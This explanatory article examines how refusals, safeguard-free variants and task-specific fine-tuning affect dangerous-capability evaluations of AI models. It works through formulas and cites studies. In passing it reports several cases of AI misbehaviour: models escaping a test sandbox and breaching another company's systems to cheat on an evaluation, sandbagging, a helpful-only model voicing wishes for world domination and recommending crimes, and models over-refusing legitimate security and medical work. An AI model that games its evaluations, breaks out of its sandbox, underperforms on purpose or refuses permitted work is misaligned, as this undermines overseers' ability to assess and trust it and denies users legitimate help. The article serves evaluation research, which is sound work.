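# Fine-tuning and safeguard-free models as tests of how thoroughly AI developers evaluate dangerous capabilities

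## What are task-specific fine-tuning and safeguard-free testing, and why do evaluators use them?

Task-specific fine-tuning and safeguard-free testing are two ways of estimating how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm. In task-specific fine-tuning, an evaluator trains a finished model further to make it as good as possible in one domain, such as finding flaws in software, and then tests it there. In safeguard-free testing, the evaluator uses a version that lacks some of the public model's protections, such as one that answers requests the public model would decline. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers use these methods because a public model can do badly on a test of dangerous skills even when it has most of them.

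### From a test score to a capability threshold

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do tasks that would matter for severe harm, such as biological weapons work or cyberattacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs these evaluations. Staff assemble a suite of tasks that stand in for the skills a malicious user would need, decide which score corresponds to a dangerous level of ability, and try to get the model to score highly. A low score lets the company argue that the model cannot do much harm and needs no special protection. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that the big developers have implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify calling their models safe.

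The tasks are only stand-ins for real-world work, so a good score can overstate how much a model would help someone do it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of 153 participants in a real laboratory found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multistage work.

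Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, following a published policy called a safety framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area that the company tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

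Every covered model at OpenAI goes through automated tests, and the results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Each test has a warning score that the company has set in advance. If the model stays under these scores, the group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. A test that underestimates the model can therefore end the inquiry before anyone has considered safeguards. Doubt can also favour caution. In August, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

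### Why a score is only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the cause could be a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little time or a refusal. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and different amounts of it produce different scores from the same model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The company takes the same position in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

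Let S be the score that the evaluator obtained, C the highest score that any realistic effort could get out of the same model, and T the score that marks the threshold. Testing establishes that S ≤ C. To treat the model as below the threshold, a developer needs C < T, which does not follow from S < T. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, raises this objection to OpenAI's wording, arguing that evaluations give a lower bound when the whole point of running them is to find an upper one. No finite set of tests can prove an upper bound, but evaluators can raise S by every means that a determined user might have, including training the model on the task and testing it without refusals, and then leave a margin for whatever they missed.

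Another worry is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability when tested. *When can we trust model evaluations?*, an early post on the subject, says the key assumption behind any test without task-specific fine-tuning is that the model is not gaming the test in this way.

Even the lower bound fails if the model cheats. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. (The break-in was itself rather good evidence of cyber ability.)

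### Refusals and the safeguards around a model

A model refuses when it declines a request, either openly or by deliberately giving a weakened answer. Late in training, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, developers train it to refuse. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, therefore store both its knowledge and its tendency to refuse. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors around the model. They include human review, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, which estimate how likely text is to be harmful and can trigger a block.

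Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its refusal behavior, but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. OpenAI's framework therefore treats refusals and filters as separate arguments for safety. A developer might claim that malicious users cannot get help because the model refuses robustly, or that monitors will stop those users if the model does help.

Neither refusal training nor filtering removes a model's underlying ability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models on chemical, biological and cyber tasks, warns that a developer can improve a safety score by tuning refusals or adding a filter without changing what the model is capable of. A tester who sees only the protected system cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are hiding it.

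That confusion mattered less while developers could say that their models had no dangerous skills. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and that classifiers would block the harmful outputs. A developer in that position needs to test the model both with and without its protections. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish both sets of results, since either alone can mislead. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the same proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, a company that tests only the protected system cannot say how much risk would arise if someone bypassed the protections.

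### Two ways to train a model further

In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer supplies prompts paired with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine how probable each next token is. In symbols, the algorithm lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens y of each answer, where x is the prompt. A customer can do this without knowing the mathematics. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer provides a file of examples, preferably at least 100 to 500, and can set how many passes the training makes through the file and roughly how much of the model it may alter. The tuned model imitates its examples, so the result depends heavily on the answers the trainer can supply.

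Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade attempts but no worked answers. Over many rounds, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells reinforcement fine-tuning to ordinary developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) presents a small set of prompts as a substitute for the large datasets that traditional fine-tuning requires. The method suits domains where a program can check success, such as attacks on a test server. Grading a laboratory procedure, by contrast, may take an expert or an experiment. Similarly, CSIS says cyber skills have advanced faster than biological ones because AI training favours abilities that are easy to validate.

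Evaluators can train a model further only to stop it refusing requests, which is called anti-refusal training, or to make it more skilled at a particular task, which is called task-specific fine-tuning. The effects can overlap, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails even when the data is harmless, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes of earlier work. OpenAI uses the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for training its own model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case.

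### Four versions of one model

An evaluator can therefore test the same model in four versions, and access to them is very uneven.

| Version | What differs | Who can make or obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Nothing: the model refuses, and any filters are on | Any user |
| Without outer filters | The model still refuses, but no filter or monitor intervenes | The developer; an institute with special access; anyone with open weights |
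| Without refusals | The model complies with harmful requests; filters may be on or off | The developer; an institute with special access; anyone with open weights who carries out anti-refusal training |
| Further trained for the task | The model has had extra practice in one domain | The developer; a customer of a fine-tuning API, within the provider's limits; anyone with open weights |

"Safeguard-free model" is a loose term for any version of a model without refusals or without the surrounding filters, so a result means little unless the evaluator says which is missing. A helpful-only model is a safeguard-free model that its developer has trained to comply with all requests. For example, OpenAI made one from GPT-4o, which its researchers used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

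Government institutes depend on the access developers give them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has run several of its tests before a model's release. This early access does not automatically include a version without refusals.

A fine-tuning API is a paid service that lets customers train a closed model without holding its weights. It gives outsiders more limited access than having the weights would, and for some leading models that access is being withdrawn. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The only Anthropic model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google remains more open, and Google Cloud uses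 Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example in its fine-tuning instructions.

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can obtain all four versions of a model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. Customers can also rent the training machinery from AWS, which extended its reinforcement fine-tuning service to OpenAI's gpt-oss and to Qwen models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). Developers of open models have looked for protections that would survive such training, such as leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this filtering worked in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

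### What a higher outside score might mean

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking challenges, and a university group then trains the same model on similar challenges and reaches 50%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the developer was careless and missed an ability that a little more work would have uncovered, or whether the extra training taught the model things it did not know before.

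How much the 50% matters depends largely on who else could do what the outsiders did. OpenAI says in its framework that testing should approximate what an adversary could extract with the expected level of access, and gives fine-tuning as an example for cases where the company will release the weights. By that standard, the 50% would count heavily against the developer of an open-weight model, because any malicious user could repeat the training. It would count for less if the university group had needed privileged access to a closed model.

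The people who started this kind of testing expected fine-tuning to become part of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, listed as an OpenAI co-author of the early paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), recalled warning the team in 2022 that the whole agenda would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He said everyone agreed that they would get there and settled for weaker elicitation in the meantime. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a little sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. He was commenting on Steven Adler's post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, which complains that such versions go untested. According to Lawfare, Adler once led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI.

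This is one participant's memory of a conversation, but writing from the period is consistent with it. OpenAI acknowledged in its first framework, from December 2023, that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities", and *When can we trust model evaluations?* classified most evaluations at the time as not using fine-tuning.

Another commenter under Adler's post doubted that developers could ever test a model's most capable version, because outsiders create it after release by fine-tuning the model and building better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Someone mostly agreed in a reply, but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either.

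## How do refusals distort capability scores, and in which directions?

When a model refuses a test question, the evaluator has no answer to grade but still has to score the question. The overall score then depends on three numbers: r, the share of questions the model refuses; c, its accuracy on the questions it attempts; and v, the average credit the evaluator gives for a refusal.

score = (1 − r) × c + r × v

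In a hypothetical test of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, a model refuses 120, so the refusal rate r is 0.6. It gets 56 of the other 80 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers, c, is 0.7. It would get 40% of the refused questions right if it tried, but the evaluator has no way of knowing this.

| How the evaluator treats the 120 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
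| Counts them as wrong (v = 0) | 56 of 200 | 28% |
| Credits each with a one-in-four guess (v = 0.25) | 56 + 30 of 200 | 43% |
| Drops them from the test | 56 of 80 | 70% |
| Real score, if the model had tried every question | 56 + 48 of 200 | 52% |

The same refusals make the model look 24 points worse than it is or 18 points better, depending on how the refusals are scored. If r is the share of questions refused, c is the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and a is the accuracy it would reach on the refused questions, its real score is (1 − r) × c + r × a. When each refusal is given credit v, the error in the reported score is r × (v − a), so the score is too low if v is below a and too high if v is above it. Dropping the refusals is the same as setting v equal to c, which assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered.

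Evaluators have not settled on one way to score refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, and five of the seven academic studies it draws on do not mention refusals. The paper points out that scoring a refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes the model when it complies. A developer deciding which safeguards a model needs should instead have the 52% that the model would score if it never refused. The direct way to get that figure is to test a safeguard-free model, though such models have flaws of their own.

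### Refused questions are not a random sample

Counting refusals as wrong answers can greatly lower a model's score. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model refused 222 of them. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% with refusals dropped. Three earlier models, two of them also from Anthropic, refused almost nothing and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. Anyone who saw only the 79.7% would have concluded that Fable 5 knew less medicine than the earlier models.

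In this case the higher figure is probably close to the truth. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, counting refusals as misses, and all three other models got 215 of those right. The refused questions can't have been especially hard, so a was probably close to c.

Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, so its score was close to meaningless. Its first diagnosis was right in four cases, or 0.36% of the total. Excluding the refusals and one reply that the researchers couldn't parse would turn this into four out of six, or 67%. When Okonkwo and colleagues asked again in plainer wording, Fable 5 answered 104 of the cases it had refused and got 39.4% of them right at the first guess, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full test. They warn that these 104 cases are self-selected, so little can be inferred from them about the remaining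 thousand.

Refusals are a bigger problem for dangerous capability evaluations than for medical exams, because they tend to fall on the questions that matter most. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Of the 111 it did screen, 82 were harmless, so its overall accuracy on those 111 would mostly reflect how well it screened harmless sequences.

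Excluding refused questions from a score overstates a model's capability if those questions are harder than the rest, and a total count of refusals cannot show whether they are. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a software environment will respond to an action, and it counts refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the 1,632 items and scored 7.29% overall, but it scored 36.84% on the items it answered. Claude Opus 5.5's score likewise rises from 26.35% to 44.93% when refusals are excluded. Every model did worse on items that depended on something more than 40 turns back, so the higher figures would overstate capability if the refusals fell mainly on those items, and would be roughly fair if the refusals were spread evenly.

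In extreme cases, a model refuses every task, so the test can't measure its capability. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier test of AI agents for protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused.

### Harmless stand-ins and multiple choice

One way around refusals is to ask about something harmless that requires similar skills. Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench to study refusals, but its design also illustrates this approach. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same while the target changes from an ordinary human protein to a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They found that refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models given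 identical prompts.

An evaluator who kept only the harmless third of these requests would get more answers from many models, but the score would measure protein design in general. That skill may well carry over to the dangerous targets, since the steps are similar, but it may carry over badly if the dangerous work depends on specialist knowledge that the harmless work doesn't require. Testing only harmless requests can therefore overstate the dangerous ability, or understate it if the model knows a notorious pathogen better than its obscure harmless relative, and the refusal rate would not reveal either error.

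Harmless questions can also trigger refusals. Four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items in GlobeBench, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards accounted for nearly all of these refusals, even though the benchmark does not test cyberattack. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble, and had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because of refusals. On one task, about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers could not investigate why, because the safety filter returned only a refusal code. A refusal rate can therefore depend on how a question is worded as much as on the model.

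Multiple choice is another way to get answers. WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has 3,668 questions with four options each. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the options, put the questions to two small open-weight models, and recorded which ones the models refused. The same models almost never refused the original multiple-choice versions, and they were about as accurate on the questions they had refused in open form as on the rest.

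Epifantsev and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. With an open question, the probability of starting a refusal rises gradually from around the eleventh layer. With multiple choice, the choice of a letter forms within a few middle layers and the refusal never builds up. The instruction to answer with a letter triggers this more than the options themselves do. In one of the two models, switching off the components that push it towards a letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, a modest effect but in the direction the researchers had predicted.

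For these models, multiple choice takes r almost to zero and removes most of the distortion. The drawback is that picking the right option out of four is easier than producing the answer unaided, and much easier than carrying out a procedure. Whether the format prevents refusals also seems to depend on where they come from. MedQA is multiple choice too, but Fable 5 still refused 17.4% of it, probably because an outside filter blocked those questions, which it can do whatever format the answer has to take.

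### Weakened answers that look like inability

In the cases so far, the evaluator knew which questions the model refused. This is harder to know with newer models, because developers now train some of them to give a safe partial answer instead of declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A general overview or a pointer to safer alternatives can score well on both. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can while leaving out operational detail.

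Withholding specifics may be good behaviour in a product, but it can make a capability test hard to interpret. When asked for the specifications of an electrical circuit for igniting fireworks, OpenAI's earlier o3 worked them out. GPT-5 declined to give specifics, but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to help with a checklist. A grader looking for correct numbers would find none in GPT-5's answer and could easily conclude that the model doesn't know the subject.

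When a grader marks a weakened answer as an honest mistake, both r and c in the formula fall. Suppose that 40 of the 120 refusals in the invented test were weakened answers marked this way (say, on an open-ended version). The recorded refusal rate would fall from 60% to 40%, and accuracy on "attempted" questions would fall from 70% to 47%, because the 56 correct answers would be divided by 120 attempts instead of 80. Counting refusals as wrong would still give 28%. Dropping them would now understate the real score of 52% by 5 points instead of overstating it by 18. A reader who tried to correct for the reported refusals would be using the wrong values of r and c.

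Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", which worked tolerably for older models but is unreliable for newer ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals collected from GPT-4o were identical, whereas newer models varied their wording and gave reasons. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with AI judges. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%.

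A model that answers "I won't" may still have the ability being tested, whereas "I don't know" is evidence that the model lacks that ability. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, note that the two kinds of response look alike, and found that they partly share a mechanism inside the model.

Yes-or-no counts of refusals also miss partial compliance. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still gave some help on the riskiest protein-design requests. FAR.AI ran into a similar problem when it tested whether attackers could get past models' safeguards. Its head, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the usual academic method of checking whether a reply begins by agreeing to help no longer works because of safe completions.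 FAR.AI instead checks whether each reply really complies, whether it is relevant to what the attacker wanted, and how many points it covers on a rubric written for that goal. This method is better, but a low rubric score can still mean either that the model held back or that it had nothing more to give.

Graders can also give a refusal too much credit. *Beyond Recall* (2026) examined 192 responses in which models said they lacked the information to answer. AI judges scored most of them at or near the bottom of the scale, where the lowest mark was 1, but gave 9.4% a score of at least 2, usually because the response recited related facts before declining. *Eywa* (2026) describes a standard scorer for long-term memory tests that can give credit when a model declines, and proposes a version that gives none. Both papers concern missing information rather than safety, but a safety refusal that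 includes background on a pathogen could earn credit in the same way. The graders may also refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a content filter blocked some of the AI judges' replies.

### Refusals on legitimate cybersecurity work

Cybersecurity suffers from all this more than most fields, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary and often the same techniques. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models while defending live systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, but 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. (Their count includes vague answers that avoid actionable detail, which text patterns can only partly identify.)

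The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them. They also refused 21.8% of requests that signalled authorisation by mentioning the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Evaluators who begin each prompt by saying that it is part of an approved safety test may therefore be lowering the score.

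The models in that study date from 2024, but more recent measurements suggest that the problem has persisted, and it looks worse for some models. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) reported on five AI agents that searched for security flaws in 13 Android apps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though both had Anthropic's access for verified cybersecurity users. The researchers saw no refusals from the other three agents, which ran on two OpenAI models and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

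That test's results are hard to interpret as a ranking of ability. When the agents had the finished app but not its source code, and attacked from another app on the same phone, the best OpenAI model succeeded against 53.8% of the apps and Opus 5 against 46.2%. Opus 5 also refused in 46.2% of its runs in that setting (the match is a coincidence). It might have come first if it had not refused, or it might have failed on those apps anyway. Zhang and colleagues say that the refusal rates reflect both the models' own behavior and blocking by the provider.

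An agent can refuse during such a test and still succeed. Of the 66 runs in which the two Claude agents refused at some point, 11 succeeded, because the agent had already saved a working exploit or carried on afterwards. That puts v at about 17%, and the agents earned this credit. Since an agent can both attempt and refuse the same long task, evaluators have to report at what point the model stopped.

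### Safeguards off for one model and not another

A "refusal rate" usually combines the effects of several safeguards that an evaluator can switch on and off separately. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes a classifier that stops the request, a refusal that the model writes itself, and a filter that removes the answer after the model has written it. Okonkwo and colleagues saw signs of more than one of these in Fable 5, which refused 305 questions on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions. Of the responses, 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. Comparisons between models are less fair when the models are tested with different safeguards.

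The most prominent recent example is an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) published it jointly in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. To reduce refusals and measure the most the American closed models could do, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks.

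The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The leading models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

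This is a sound comparison of ability, and switching off the filters was the right decision. If the institutes had tested the public versions of the American models, blocked requests would have counted as failures, and Kimi K3 might have looked close to models that are well ahead of it. Disabling the outer filters does not remove the refusals trained into a model, and the assessment does not report how many of these remained. But any remaining refusals would have lowered the American models' scores, so the true gap would be wider than the reported one, and Kimi K3 would still trail.

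The comparison does not show which model would be more useful to an attacker. Someone with an ordinary account gets the American models with their safeguards on, and the institutes did not publish scores for those versions. Such a person might get more out of Kimi K3, even though it is less capable, because it attempts the task. Its open weights could also help an attacker, since copies can run without any monitoring, as UK AISI points out in its trends report. The assessment does not report any tests of what further training would add.

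The scores also have limits that have little to do with refusals but matter for judging risk. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

The Kimi K3 assessment states what the institutes switched off, but CAISI's earlier summary of its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, from December 2025, doesn't state whether safeguards were on or how refusals counted. It gives cyber scores for closed and open models side by side and refers readers to another report for its methods. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 24 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on one cyber benchmark and almost 3 points lower on the other. The difference could come from refusals or from what the two benchmarks test, but the summary doesn't include enough information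 to tell.

### When the end of refusals looks like new ability

Suppose an outside group trains the invented model to stop refusing and tests it again. The score rises from 28% to 52%, but the model has learned nothing new about the subject. The whole gain, r × (a − v) = 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points, comes from removing refusals that hid what the model could already do. The group could still truthfully announce that it had nearly doubled the model's performance, and a newspaper might report that further training had made the model much more dangerous.

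Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in a real case in *Beyond Refusal*. They asked Google's open-weight Gemma, and a version whose refusals someone else had already weakened, to repair security flaws in Java programs. They split each result into coverage (whether the answer was usable) and quality (how good the usable answers were). This split is the formula with v set to zero, except that unusable answers include garbled ones as well as refusals.

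The ordinary model gave usable answers to 29.9% of 177 repair tasks and produced patches that compiled for 9.0% of the tasks. The modified version gave usable answers to 67.8% and produced patches that compiled for 32.8%. Compiled patches thus rose by a factor of about 3.6, of which 2.3 came from more usable answers and 1.6 from a higher share of those answers compiling. Most of the apparent improvement came from giving usable answers to more tasks, which may reflect greater willingness. The counts of patches that passed all the tests were six and two, too few to support much of a conclusion.

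Much of this depended on how the request was worded. When the request used neutral language about code review, the ordinary model gave 32 usable answers out of 59. When the prompt stated that the review was authorised, it gave 13, and with more security terminology it gave 8, which agrees with what Campbell and colleagues found for students. Under neutral wording, the ordinary model produced slightly more repairs that fully succeeded in Java than the model with refusals removed, and also more in Python and C/C++. If removing refusals had made Gemma better at security work in general, the modified model should have kept its advantage under neutral wording.

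A larger study found a similar result. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) reduced refusals in 24 open-weight models from ten developers, then tested each on a sample of MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. One model's score fell by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other score moved by more than 0.006. The models' general knowledge was therefore about the same as before, but a test this broad could miss a change in a narrower skill such as hacking or virology.

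The study found that refusals fell by different amounts depending on the subject and the prompts. The average drop was 15.5 percentage points for cybercrime and 13.3 for chemical and biological topics, and some models barely changed. In Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, cybersecurity refusals fell from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on prompts from established benchmarks. On those benchmarks, chemical and biological refusals fell from 100% to 88%, so someone who tested that version on biology and called it refusal-free would still be measuring refusals. The researchers detected refusals with 31 text patterns and acknowledge that these may miss subtler refusals, such as weakened answers, so the true totals could be higher.

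To help tell willingness from skill, the evaluator can compare the two versions on only the questions that the original model attempted. In the invented test, if accuracy on those 80 questions stays at 70% after the training, the gain came from the other 120, and nothing suggests that the model has become more skilled. If accuracy on the 80 rises to 85%, something besides willingness has also changed.

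### What a report must state

A reader can correct for refusals only if the evaluator publishes the parts of the formula along with the total. That means stating:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, and which of its filters and trained-in refusals were still active, for every model in a comparison;
- how many questions the model refused, broken down by topic and level of danger, with blocked requests counted separately from refusals that the model wrote;
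- how the evaluator identified refusals and weakened answers, and how well a sample of those decisions agreed with human experts;
- the accuracy on attempted questions, the credit given for a refusal, and the score under each treatment;
- the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, and whether a refusal ended the task.

A reader can use r and c to calculate limits on the model's real score without knowing anything about the refused questions. The real score is (1 − r) × c if the model would have got all of them wrong, and (1 − r) × c + r if it would have got all of them right, so the limits are always r apart. For the invented test, they are 28% and 88%. For Fable 5, they are 79.7% and 97.2% on MedQA, which is still informative, but 0.4% and 99.7% on RareBench, a range too wide to be informative.

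An evaluator can compare these limits with a capability threshold. If the developer considers a score of 60% dangerous, the invented model could be on either side of the threshold, and its reported score of 28% is no reason to treat it as safe. If the threshold is 90%, refusals alone cannot account for the model scoring below it on that test. The limits hold only if the evaluator has identified the weakened answers, because each one mistaken for a genuine error lowers the upper limit without reducing what the model can do.

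## Is a safeguard-free model a fair stand-in for the released one?

Testing a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers everything, avoids the problem of refusals, but the result applies to the released model only if the two have the same abilities. They may not, because the helpful-only model was specially trained and has different weights.

### Why there is rarely a clean "before" version

Developers rarely finish training a useful model before they teach it to refuse requests. Training first produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well write another exam question instead of an answer, so it would do badly on most capability tests. Later training teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes this later stage as a single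 effort to make an assistant that fits the values in the company's published constitution. OpenAI went further with GPT-5 and rewarded helpfulness and safety together. Any copy saved during training would therefore lack some of the finished model's usefulness or already have some of its caution.

Even a base model may have learned to refuse harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, trained open base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, even though the study hadn't trained them to. They had presumably learned to refuse from the many chatbot conversations now on the internet.

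A developer that wants a helpful-only model therefore has to make one, either by omitting or reducing the safety part of the later training or by training a finished model to comply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a helpful-only variant with "reduced safety training", which suggests that it still had some. The developer may also make the variant before the main model is finished. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot, a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

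### What helpful-only training does to a model

The study examined five existing helpful-only models. The researchers measured how often each complied with StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and whether it stood by its answers when the user asked about them afterwards. They also looked for hostile or power-seeking answers, agreement with users' delusions, deliberate failure at arithmetic, and political censorship.

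| Helpful-only version | Made from | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasionally misaligned, mostly in asking for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better; endorsed delusions |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often refused harmful requests; expressed regret after complying |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Refused some harmful requests; endorsed delusions; sandbagged much more than the ordinary Opus 4.5 |
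| Jinx 32B | The open-weight Qwen3-32B | Often egregiously misaligned; expressed regret; endorsed delusions; still refused some questions about China |
| "Abliterated" Qwen3.5 | The open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its weights edited to weaken refusals | Somewhat misaligned; endorsed delusions; often gave strongly pro-government answers about China |

Most of the five also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts.

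Misalignment here means bad behaviour well beyond complying with harmful requests. Jinx recommended crimes to users, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes cited made-up instructions to ignore human laws. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a milder case in a helpful-only GPT-4o, which scored 7% on the paper's misalignment measure before any further training. Training it on harmless human-written data, or on examples of gaming a task's grading, raised the score to as much as three times that. An evaluator who fine-tunes a helpful-only model for a task could amplify faults in the same way.

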